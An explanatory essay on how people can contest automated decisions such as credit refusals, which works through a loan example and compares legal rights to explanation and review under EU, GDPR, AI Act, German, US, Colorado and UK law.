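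Common sense can also mislead people about the other two methods. A lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 18-year-old, and very high incomes sometimes come from irregular self-employment. The experiment doesn't show how often real lenders' models behave as oddly as the first tree. That tree classified 68 per cent of applicants correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70 per cent.

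### Correcting the income

The payslips make a much better case. When the lender reruns its model with an income of €2,400, the estimated probability of default falls from 0.23 to 0.17, and its own rule says to approve. Freiesleben and colleagues set out the argument as a theorem:

1. The lender's model and threshold give the right decision for any true set of details.
2. The applicant proves that the details on file were wrong and what the true ones are.
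3. With the true details, the model and threshold approve.
4. So approval was the epistemically correct decision, and the refusal was wrong.

The assumption that the model is right is a strong one, but the lender can't easily dispute it. The lender had no reason to trust the model at €1,900 if it can't be trusted at €2,400.

Some corrections don't overturn a refusal. If the estimate falls at a constant rate as income rises, an applicant who really earned €2,000 would score about 0.22 and still be refused. The theorem also requires all the true details, not just the one the applicant disputes. A lender that rechecks the whole file might find a debt it had missed, and the estimate might then be 0.21 even with the higher income.

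To find out in advance whether a correction would change the decision, applicants would need to see the model's output for a limited set of other inputs, which the paper calls what-if access. The lender could also rerun the model whenever someone proves a mistake, which would take very little effort.

### Ten equally accurate models

Suppose instead that the €1,900 was correct. The lender trains ten more models on the same data, varying only choices it could reasonably have made differently, such as the random numbers that start the training. All ten are equally accurate overall, but four would approve this applicant and six would refuse. Researchers call a group of equally accurate models like this a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. They call the models' disagreement about a particular person predictive multiplicity.

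Freiesleben and colleagues use it to put a lower limit on the chance of error:

chance of error ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse) = min(0.4, 0.6) = 0.4

Six models refuse this applicant and four approve, so at least four of the ten are wrong, whichever decision is correct. A model picked at random from this process therefore has at least a 0.4 chance of being wrong about this applicant.

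The lender could reply that 40 per cent isn't the chance that its refusal was wrong. The figure applies to a model picked before anyone has seen its answer, and the lender already knows that its own model refused. If refusal is correct, only the four models that approve are wrong, and the lender isn't using any of them. The count alone doesn't show how likely it is that approval was correct.

The lender could also point out that some model has to decide borderline cases, and that approving everyone whom any of the ten models would approve would exceed its risk limit. It might have a good reason to prefer its own model, such as better results on recent loans, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply. Ten models are also a small sample, so another ten might easily produce two approvals or six.

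How far the estimates differ also matters. If four models put the probability of default at 0.19 and six put it at 0.23, the estimates are close and the applicant is just near the limit. If four put it at 0.05 and six at 0.35, the average is 0.23, but the lender can't tell from its method whether this is a very safe borrower or a very risky one. The formula gives 0.4 in both cases, but the wide disagreement is a much better reason for a loan officer to examine the application.

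The payslips are stronger evidence than either kind of disagreement because the lender can apply its own rule to €2,400 and get an approval, whereas the ten models only make the refusal doubtful. In Huang and Grote's terms, evidence meets a triggering standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, and an overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. They define contestability by the triggering standard. The corrected income meets the overturn standard, while four approvals out of ten meet only the triggering standard. Freiesleben and colleagues nevertheless list both kinds of evidence at the same level.

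The paper recommends that deciders tell people how much the models disagree about their case, which is more modest than the theorem suggests. The lender would have to draw the comparison models at random, without looking at the applicant's details, because otherwise either side could search for models that give the answer it wants.

### Facts that the model leaves out

A model uses only the inputs its developers chose. Suppose the applicant did earn €1,900 in March but had already signed a contract for a job paying €3,000 from April. The 0.23 may be accurate for people with those details on file, but most of them have no such contract. Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact "overruling evidence" if considering it would change the decision. One of their examples is a student who answers an accusation of cheating with handwritten notes and earlier drafts.

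They appeal to the principle of total evidence, associated with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which says that beliefs should take account of all the available evidence. They also offer a theorem that ideal models make no more mistakes, on average, with more information. This is true of the number of mistakes when the threshold is 0.5, but it can be false at the lender's threshold. Suppose the lender approves 200 people whose true probability of default is 0.19, and 38 of them default. New information shows that half of them are at 0.21 and half at 0.17. The lender now refuses the riskier hundred, 79 of whom would have repaid, and approves the other hundred, 17 of whom default, so the number of mistakes rises from 38 to 96.

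Weighting mistakes by their cost repairs the theorem. A limit of 0.20 makes sense if a default costs the lender four times as much as turning away a good customer. With those costs set at 4 and 1, more information lowers the total cost from 152 to 147. It therefore still helps the lender, though only slightly here, and it may hurt many applicants who would have repaid.

Applicants also choose what to send, and someone may mention a new job but not a new debt. The lender's model can't process an employment contract, so a person has to judge how much it reduces the risk, and the applicant has to persuade that person. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation. They think decision-makers have most reason to listen when their model predicts poorly or is uncertain about the applicant. Some people will have no evidence to offer, like the paper's imaginary applicant who looks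 certain to default but would later win the lottery and repay.

### Choosing what to ask the model

Counterfactuals are more useful for challenging discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues mostly leave aside. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom a model would have accepted if he had one more year of experience. It would also have accepted him with his actual experience if he were white. The second counterfactual gives him a strong reason to demand a review, though it doesn't prove that the model misjudged his ability. An employer that reported only the smallest change would tell him about the extra year but not about race.

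An employer would have trouble reporting every suspicious counterfactual, even if it wanted to. A model might still reject a nonwhite woman if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. With ten yes-or-no features that an employer may not use, it would have to check 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, combinations of changes. The model may also rely on a proxy for a forbidden feature, such as a postcode that indicates race. If race isn't one of the model's inputs, nobody can directly test how changing the applicant's race would affect the decision.

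Counterfactuals can also fail to show that a generally sound pattern doesn't fit a particular person. Huang and Grote describe a model that puts Yaojun at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and in their example patients with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" would help him only if he knew enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't apply.

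The choice of counterfactual also matters when the data is wrong. Suppose a lender has recorded too low an income for an applicant who earns €2,400. The applicant will spot the mistake if the lender writes that an income of €2,150 would have been enough, but not if it writes that two more years of credit history would have been. Both statements may be true, and a lender that wants to avoid trouble can choose the second. Huang and Grote therefore recommend that deciders show people the data held about them and ask whether it is correct.

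For other kinds of error, they propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, could have asked whether a better result on the personality test would have got him an interview, and then asked about his race. Behm, rather than the employer, would have chosen which counterfactuals he saw. He would still have needed evidence that his illness affected the test but not his work, and he had that evidence in reports from earlier jobs.

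Because people may not know what to ask, Huang and Grote would also provide case workers who understand the model and the law. They compare a case worker to a doctor who asks a patient with headaches about changes the patient hadn't thought relevant. Case workers would make the scheme more expensive, but Huang and Grote don't settle how much expense is reasonable.

The limit on questions protects other people's data and the lender's secrets. If the lender's model added up 20 weighted inputs and converted the total to a probability, an applicant who was given exact probabilities could work out every weight with 21 well-chosen questions. A limit of ten questions per person wouldn't prevent this if three applicants pooled their answers. The lender could answer only "approve" or "refuse", which reveals less, but then an applicant couldn't see how close a correction had brought them to the threshold.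 An independent case worker who ran the questions and kept the answers confidential might be a better solution.

Another worry is gaming, since someone who learns that €2,150 is enough might apply after a month of unusual overtime. Huang and Grote add that privileged people find this easier, which could worsen inequality over time. But the applicant can't change what they earned before the refusal on 3 March, so gaming is mainly a risk in later applications, where the lender can ask for payslips covering several months.

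Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge similar objections about cost and secrecy, but reply that the right to contest a decision means little to people who can't get the evidence. They suggest that a decider who can't afford to support challenges perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. This is a convincing argument for showing people their data and rerunning the model after a correction, but a less convincing one for training ten more models, each of which would have to meet the same fairness standards as the first.

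### Checking a decision against formal rules

An organisation can also check whether a decision followed its rules without looking inside the model. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020), in *Contestable Black Boxes*, propose that every contestable system should come with a "compliance contract", a formal statement of the rules it must obey. The organisation would prepare it in four steps:

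1. Lawyers and developers list the laws and policies that apply.
2. They translate each one into a requirement specific enough to check.
3. Developers write the requirements in a language that software can process.
4. Staff from across the organisation, and where possible users and regulators, discuss and approve the result.

When someone contests a decision, software compares the records of that decision with the contract. The paper's example is Lufthansa, whose pricing software raised fares by up to 30 per cent after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The German competition authority investigated and cleared the airline, but did not accept that the software's autonomy made any difference. A contract for such a system might require the airline to sell all its cheaper seats before offering more expensive ones, and to keep each price band within 30 per cent of its average for the same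 route and day over the previous five years. To check this, the airline would need records of when each band sold out and what it cost.

The lender's contract could require it to refuse applicants only above 0.20 and never to use an income figure more than 90 days old. If the €1,900 was two years old, refusal 4471 would meet the threshold rule but break the 90-day rule. If an employee mistyped the income yesterday, the refusal would break neither rule, even though the law requires accurate information. Aler Tubella and colleagues accept that their method works best for clear rules that depend little on the outside world.

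Much therefore depends on how lawyers and developers translate the law into a contract. Someone has to choose limits such as 30 per cent or 90 days, and under a 30 per cent limit, a fare 29 per cent above average passes. Under the paper's proposal, compliance with a contract approved by a regulator would be enough to dismiss a legal complaint. Every complaint affected by a poor translation would then be dismissed, so people also need a way to contest the contract itself.

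Writing the rules in logic can take a lot of work. Henin and Le Métayer's Algocate, an interactive tool from 2021, uses norms to generate evidence for and against a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues consider it difficult to use in practice because someone has to specify all the decision norms and rank the strength of the arguments. This is feasible for a threshold of 0.20, but it would be far harder for a shop that lets its refund agent make exceptions for customers with a good excuse, since nobody can list every good excuse in advance.

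### Disputing a particular premise

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) treats a challenge as a structured argument between the decision subject and a representative of the organisation. Each side has to answer the other's latest point, and the side that runs out of strong enough answers loses.

In the loan case, the lender would first assert that it was right to refuse. The applicant would deny this, which amounts to asking why. The lender would reply that the estimate was 0.23 and the limit is 0.20. The applicant could dispute only the estimate, and the lender would have to defend it by pointing to the income of €1,900 in its file. The applicant would answer with the payslips, which keeps the argument on the one fact in dispute.

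Under the proposal, arguments from observed facts are the strongest and bare assertions are the weakest. Here both sides rely on a document, so the ranking doesn't determine whether a payslip outweighs a lender's file. The organisation has to decide that in advance or let people argue about it.

Dignum and colleagues note that people could also object that the lender applied the wrong rule, treated adult children as dependants, or approved someone else with the same details. An automatic arbitrator would need a strict list of the arguments it accepts, and they add that people might contest this list too. The contents of the list matter because a lender that accepted only corrections of fact would never have to explain why it approved someone at 0.24.

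*ABDA-NL* (2026) presents a working tool for exploring arguments like these. The user selects a conclusion and sees the rule behind it, the facts that support the rule, and the possible objections. An objection can rebut a conclusion by supporting an incompatible one, or undercut a rule by giving a reason not to apply it in a particular case. For example, an applicant could rebut the refusal with a rule that people with a guarantor get loans, or undercut the 0.20 rule by arguing that it doesn't apply to estimates from outdated incomes.

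The tool also lists pairs of rules that lead to contradictory conclusions and lets the user decide which takes priority. This is a good way to see how much a result depends on the ranking. In a real dispute, however, whoever sets the ranking may control the outcome, and the lender is unlikely to give applicants that power. Users can write rules in ordinary language, which makes them easier to enter, but people still have to agree on what the rules should be.

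### Challenging the rule itself

Payslips and rival models can show only that the lender misjudged an applicant whose probability of default was below the 0.20 limit. An applicant who thinks the limit itself is too strict needs a different argument. The limit balances the cost of a default against the cost of turning away a good customer. If a default loses the lender €4,000 and a repaid loan earns it €1,000, the lender breaks even at a default probability of 0.20.

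The applicant might argue that the lender should also count the harm to people it refuses who would have repaid. If that harm is worth €500 per person, the break-even point rises to about 0.27, and someone at 0.23 gets a loan. The lender could answer that defaults harm borrowers as well. Counting €1,000 of harm per default brings the break-even point back to about 0.23. More data might improve these estimates, but it can't settle whose losses the lender ought to count. Binns's proposal that both sides argue from principles they can share is meant for disagreements of this kind.

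Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, count a challenge as successful if it leads to a change in the system, such as a new model or an audit, even if the original decision stands. Their formal test is easy to pass because it requires only that each affected party could succeed in at least one case. They also warn that individual complaints may not fix a systemic problem unless someone combines them.

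In 2020, British students got their algorithm-generated grades overturned through public protest. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had used an algorithm to set final grades after the pandemic prevented exams. Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the ‘decisions’?* (2021) recounts that students objected to socioeconomic discrimination and had no process for appealing their grades. After the protests, the authorities replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments. An appeal process might have corrected some individual grades, but the students were objecting to how the algorithm graded everyone.

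## Legal rights to reasons and to a challenge

Students graded by Ofqual's algorithm won by protesting in large numbers. A person refused by one lender has much less leverage, and needs a legal right to learn the reasons and to make someone reconsider the decision.

### The duty of EU institutions to state reasons

Since the 1950s, the European treaties have required the institutions they set up to give reasons for their decisions. The requirement is now in Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which says every legal act must state its reasons. According to the Court of Justice, the reasons must be clear enough for the person affected to see why the institution decided as it did, and for a court to review the decision. The institution doesn't have to answer every point raised.

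The reasons must also arrive on time. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), the European Parliament had excluded a man from a recruitment competition without properly telling him why. The Court held that an institution must in principle give its reasons with its decision, and can't make up for leaving them out by explaining itself once the case is in court. American courts treat late reasons similarly under *Chenery*.

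Inadequate reasons and an unlawful decision are separate defects. In *Commission v Sytraval* (1998), security companies had complained to the European Commission that France was giving unlawful aid to a competitor owned by the post office. The Commission rejected the complaint, and a lower court annulled the rejection. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment because the Commission's reasons were inadequate, but criticised the lower court for confusing that defect with mistakes in the Commission's assessment.

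What a person has to argue depends on whether the decision lacks reasons or gives wrong ones. Suppose an EU agency refuses someone a grant because its file contains the wrong income. If the refusal letter gives the figure and the rule, the agency has met its duty to state reasons, and the applicant must argue that it got the facts wrong. If the letter says only "application unsuitable", the applicant can have the refusal annulled even if it was correct. The agency may then refuse again with proper reasons, so the applicant may gain only specific reasons to challenge.

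### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

Article 296 doesn't bind private companies. For them, the main European rules on automated decisions are two articles of the GDPR.

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. Under Article 22(3), a company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(3) doesn't cover decisions authorised by law, but the law that authorises them must lay down its own safeguards.

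Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask a company whether it makes such decisions about them and, if so, demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences for them. The company normally has a month to reply. The opening words of Article 15(1) also entitle people to the data itself, which is how the loan applicant could discover the €1,900.

Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears only in the GDPR's preamble, which isn't binding. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi therefore argued in 2017 that the GDPR gave people no right to an explanation of individual decisions. In 2025, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does give people this right.

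### The €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that because of a trade secret it didn't have to disclose more than it already had.

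In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency, which had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The ruling became final, but the agency disclosed nothing further. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city replied that the agency had already done enough. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the agency ought to disclose. The expert's list consisted of:

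- the data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the agency gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether its account was true. She had good reason to check, because the score the agency had sent her indicated very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on a profile that rated her as not creditworthy enough for a payment of €10 a month.

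The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The judges based this wording partly on the Czech and Polish versions of the GDPR, which use words for "procedure" and "principles" where the English has "logic". They also argued from the purpose of the right to an explanation, since people who don't understand the reasons for a decision can't make full use of their right to contest it.

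Neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency also can't use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. In the loan case, the lender could write that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been €2,400. But the judgment doesn't settle who chooses which data to vary, so a lender could still choose an example that doesn't mention income.

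The words "actually applied" require the explanation to match the procedure the company used. A respectable justification written afterwards, which Babic and colleagues would allow, isn't enough. The judges also held that the agency had to explain any difference between its real profile of CK and the one it had reported to her.

CK herself may not be able to check the explanation, though. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough to verify it. The judges answered that she can check her own data by asking for a copy. If the agency believes anything else she needs would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much she may see. The judges also held that the GDPR doesn't allow an Austrian law that excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a trade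 secret.

This way of dealing with secrets is sensible but slow. By the time of the judgment in February 2025, CK had held a final ruling in her favour for more than five years and still had no proper explanation of why she was refused a €10 contract.

Her right also depended on an automated decision having been made. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has held that the mere possibility of harm from a score is not enough for a claim under Article 15(1)(h). So someone can't use that provision to find out how an agency would score them before they apply for anything.

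### SCHUFA's secrecy defence

German credit agencies had been able to rely on a 2014 ruling of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's top civil court. As recently as April 2025, a regional court in Bayreuth noted that existing case law treated SCHUFA's algorithms and the weights it gave its data as trade secrets (LG Bayreuth, 2025). On 21 October 2026 the Bundesgerichtshof decided four new cases against SCHUFA.

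*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a dispute over the disclosure of credit scoring. In October 2023 a man received a letter from SCHUFA with a table of all the scores it had sent its customers about him in the past year. The estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 per cent to 22.43 per cent in reports to the same bank, and nothing in the letter explained the difference. The higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it had weighted the data, and SCHUFA appealed.

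SCHUFA won all four appeals, so the court in Dresden must hear the cases again and examine each score separately. But the judges' written reasons help consumers more than the result suggests. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges rejected the general claim that explaining the weighting would reveal a protected algorithm. If a score really decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history, and how it weighed those ratings against each other. The claimants must redraft two requests that the judges found too vague. They may also get no explanation of their "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for the consumers themselves, because the judges doubted that the right to an explanation covers a score on which no business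 acts.

The rulings also make it easier to prove that a score determined a decision. In OLG Nürnberg (2025), an appeal court placed the whole burden of proof on the consumer. It didn't require the credit agency to help, since the agency can't see how its customers decide either. People's right therefore depended on facts held by a bank. The Bundesgerichtshof named six appeal courts that had asked too much of consumers. It now presumes that the score caused the refusal if the refusal came soon after SCHUFA sent the score. Beata Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder rule" in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026). To rebut the presumption, SCHUFA would probably need evidence from the bank, which can provide it more easily than the applicant can.

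Hubrig's main point, however, is that people get the fuller explanation only after they have lost a loan or a flat, so a right meant to give them control over their data becomes a way to limit damage. The criticism is fair where a file is long, because a copy of the data doesn't show which entries are worth correcting before applying. But the GDPR ties the duty to explain to automated decisions, and its words "at least in those cases" leave room for a broader duty without imposing one.

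SCHUFA began moving to a new scoring model in spring 2026, but the four cases concern scores from 2022 and 2023. SCHUFA can comply with any order from the Dresden court to explain those scores only if it kept the old model's weights.

### New rules for consumer credit

Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive has given people who apply for consumer credit in the EU further rights when a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data. They are entitled to get a clear explanation of the assessment, express a view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The assessment only has to involve automated processing, so a lender can't avoid these rights by having an employee take the final step.

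The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) notes that the directive had to be written into national law by 20 November 2025. The German parliament used the bill that did this to add a rule on scoring, § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which also took effect on 20 November 2026.

Six days later, Germany's data protection authorities explained their reading of § 37a in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). They regard it as a further exception to the ban in Article 22(1), for decisions that national law authorises. It doesn't by itself permit the processing of personal data, so a company still needs one of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds. The authorities also want companies to consider the lists of criteria in § 37a when they produce scores that fall outside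 Article 22.

Because § 37a relies on the exception for national law, the right to contest in Article 22(3) doesn't automatically apply. People scored under § 37a depend on the safeguards in German law and, for consumer credit, in the directive. They still have the right to an explanation, because Article 15(1)(h) applies whichever exception a company uses.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Many decisions fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a human takes a real part in them. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover these too. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as one used for recruitment, credit scoring or access to public benefits. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand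 "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 places the duty to explain a decision on the organisation that uses the system (the bank in a case like SCHUFA's), not on the supplier. It excludes systems for running critical infrastructure and does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. It gives no right to contest the decision, so an applicant who learns that a score of 0.23 was the main reason for a refusal must find another legal basis for challenging it.

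The EU has since postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, reports that the EU adopted the amendment on 8 July 2026 and that the rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027. Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026) says the EU delayed the rules because the regulatory infrastructure they depend on wasn't ready.

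It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, because neither summary mentions it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act, which classify high-risk systems and set out the duties of those who supply and use them. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies. If the adopted amendment covers only those three sections, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

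Even then, a bank could argue that it owes nobody an explanation yet. Article 86 applies to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, has been postponed. A refused applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that the list already exists. The bank's argument is at least as strong, so an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone before December 2027.

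### The proposed change to Article 22

The Commission also proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, which is now framed as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The new version would instead list the conditions under which companies may make such decisions, and these conditions are much the same as the present exceptions. The main practical change is that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

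A customer can now object that a lender doesn't need to automate its refusals, since loan officers managed without software for a long time. The change would remove that objection but keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendment. It had not changed the law by 26 November 2026, when the Datenschutzkonferenz was still applying the existing Article 22, with its ban and three exceptions.

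### Credit refusals in the United States

Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to explain why they refuse credit, whether a person or a computer makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give "specific reasons" or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days.

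Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that denies credit to give the principal reasons. It is not enough to cite internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and the lender may not omit a principal reason because applicants might not see its connection with creditworthiness. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

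The commentary offers two ways of finding the reasons behind a score. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose a lender's system awards points for each factor, as follows:

| | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 12 | 18 |
| Average of those who just passed | 25 | 24 |
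| Average of all applicants | 23 | 32 |

The applicant scored 13 points lower on income and 6 lower on credit history than those who just passed, so income is the main reason for the refusal. Compared with all applicants, the applicant scored 11 points lower on income and 14 lower on credit history, which makes credit history the main reason. The lender may use either method. This disagreement matters less than the similar one between LIME and SHAP, because the lender would usually list both factors.

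The notice would probably list insufficient income for the amount requested, which is one of the reasons on the government's sample form. This is a useful hint if our applicant earns more than the file shows. But the lender needn't state the income it used or explain why a factor counted against the applicant. If the figure came from a credit reporting agency, a second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets the applicant get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate. This procedure doesn't cover a wrong figure from the lender's own records.

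Regulation B does more to preserve the record of a decision. A lender must generally keep a consumer's application, the information it used and the statement of reasons for 25 months. However, it doesn't have to reconsider its decision. An applicant can sue over an inadequate notice and recover their losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000 and legal fees, but correcting the notice doesn't improve their chances of getting the loan.

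### The Houston teachers

Americans can also rely on the Constitution when they challenge government decisions, because it forbids the government to take away life, liberty or property without due process of law. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that this makes contestability a legal requirement for many automated government decisions. The Supreme Court has long held that people must receive notice that gives them a chance to present their objections.

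A federal court in Texas applied this principle to secret scores in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system that estimates a teacher's effect on students' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. A private company, SAS, owned the system and treated its equations and source code as trade secrets. The teachers' union and several teachers sued.

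The district conceded that teachers couldn't reproduce their own scores. It relied on the company's scores without checking them. The judge, Stephen Smith, pointed out that a score might be wrong because of anything from a typing mistake to a fault in the code. An earlier appeal court ruling required the district to tell a teacher the cause of a dismissal in enough detail to show any error in it. Smith found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, and allowed this part of their claim to go to trial.

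Even a proven mistake was hard to correct. The system compared teachers with one another, so the district couldn't change one teacher's data without rerunning the whole analysis. The district had told teachers that a new run would be expensive and might change everyone else's results. The loan applicant is better off, because the lender can quickly rerun its model for one person. When an organisation scores people relative to each other, correcting one person's score may lower someone else's, which gives the organisation a reason to resist corrections.

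Smith did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. He wrote that if a public body relies on secret algorithms in a way that denies due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets alone. In CK's case, the European judges instead let a court examine the secret and decide how much to disclose. The American remedy suits a school district, which can assess teachers in other ways, but it would be harsh on a business whose only product is the score.

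The teachers' victory was limited. Smith rejected their other constitutional claims, including the argument that it was irrational to use the scores at all. The parties settled in October 2017, before a trial on whether the district had broken the law. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores for as long as the teachers couldn't independently test or challenge them. A ruling by a single trial court doesn't bind other courts, and the due process clause doesn't protect people against private lenders or employers.

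*Challenging the Machine* recommends that government contracts bar suppliers from using secrecy claims to obstruct a challenge. It also recommends that people be free to raise anything relevant under the law, even if the software ignores it. If a statute grants benefits for "medical necessity", an applicant should be able to prove it with evidence the software never considered. This second recommendation would cover what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence.

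### Colorado's law and draft rules

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. The narrower replacement applies from January 2027 and covers decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and credit in which automated technology materially influences the outcome. After an adverse decision, the company has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. The person can ask it to correct factual mistakes in their data, and can request human review and reconsideration as far as this is commercially reasonable. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and people can't sue under it themselves.

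The attorney general's department published an interim draft of the detailed rules on 6 October 2026. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment that Kerry Thornhill filed on it later that month. Thornhill is mainly concerned that companies might disclose only categories of data. A job applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the employer instead discloses that it required twelve months of relevant experience and that its records showed four, the applicant can dispute the records, the requirement or the inference.

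Thornhill also asks for reviewers who can change the decision, protection against avoidable harm during the review, and records, made at the time, of what the reviewer actually considered. These records would make superficial reviews harder to hide. Thornhill also wants companies to explain separately what produced the system's output and why they acted on it, which is close to the distinction between explanation and justification. These are one person's proposals, and Thornhill doesn't claim that Colorado law already requires them.

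The right to correct data may also fail to cover inferences. An applicant can correct a wrongly recorded income of €1,900, but a company could argue that an estimated default probability of 0.23 is an inference and contains no factual error. The comment partly addresses this gap, as Thornhill would let people separately question a company's reliance on an inference or a score.

### The United Kingdom

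The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions about people if they put safeguards in place. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

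Article 22C requires safeguards that give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These safeguards apply whether the organisation relies on a contract, consent or a statute. In that respect Article 22C is broader than the EU's Article 22(3), but its duty to inform is vaguer. British courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account when deciding how much information is enough, but the judgment doesn't bind them.

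Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it, so an organisation can't escape the rules by having an employee click "approve" on every result. When deciding whether involvement was meaningful, the organisation must consider how far profiling determined the outcome. The government can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. These could exclude sham reviews or accept quite superficial ones.

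Since June 2026 the Act has also required organisations to make it easy for people to complain about how they handle personal data. They must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days. A person who is still dissatisfied can go to the data protection regulator or to court.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What triggers the right | What the decider must disclose | Who reviews | What can follow | What it excludes |
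|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty to state reasons | A legal act by an EU institution | Its reasons, together with the act | EU courts | Annulment, after which the institution may decide again | Private companies |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects | The person's data and the procedure and principles actually applied | Someone at the company, then a regulator or court | Correction, reconsideration, compensation | Decisions a human really makes, and secrets that outweigh access |
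| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on an Annex III system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nobody in particular | An explanation | Critical infrastructure, and cases that other EU law covers |
| US credit notices | A refusal of credit, automated or not | The principal reasons | Nobody at the lender | Damages for a bad notice | How a factor counted |
| US due process | A government body taking away liberty or property | Enough to show an error | A hearing officer or court | A court can stop the practice | Private companies |
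| Colorado | An adverse decision that technology materially influenced | The decision and the technology's part in it | A person at the company, if commercially reasonable | Correction and reconsideration | Private lawsuits |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Someone at the organisation, then a regulator or court | Reconsideration, compensation | Decisions with meaningful human involvement |

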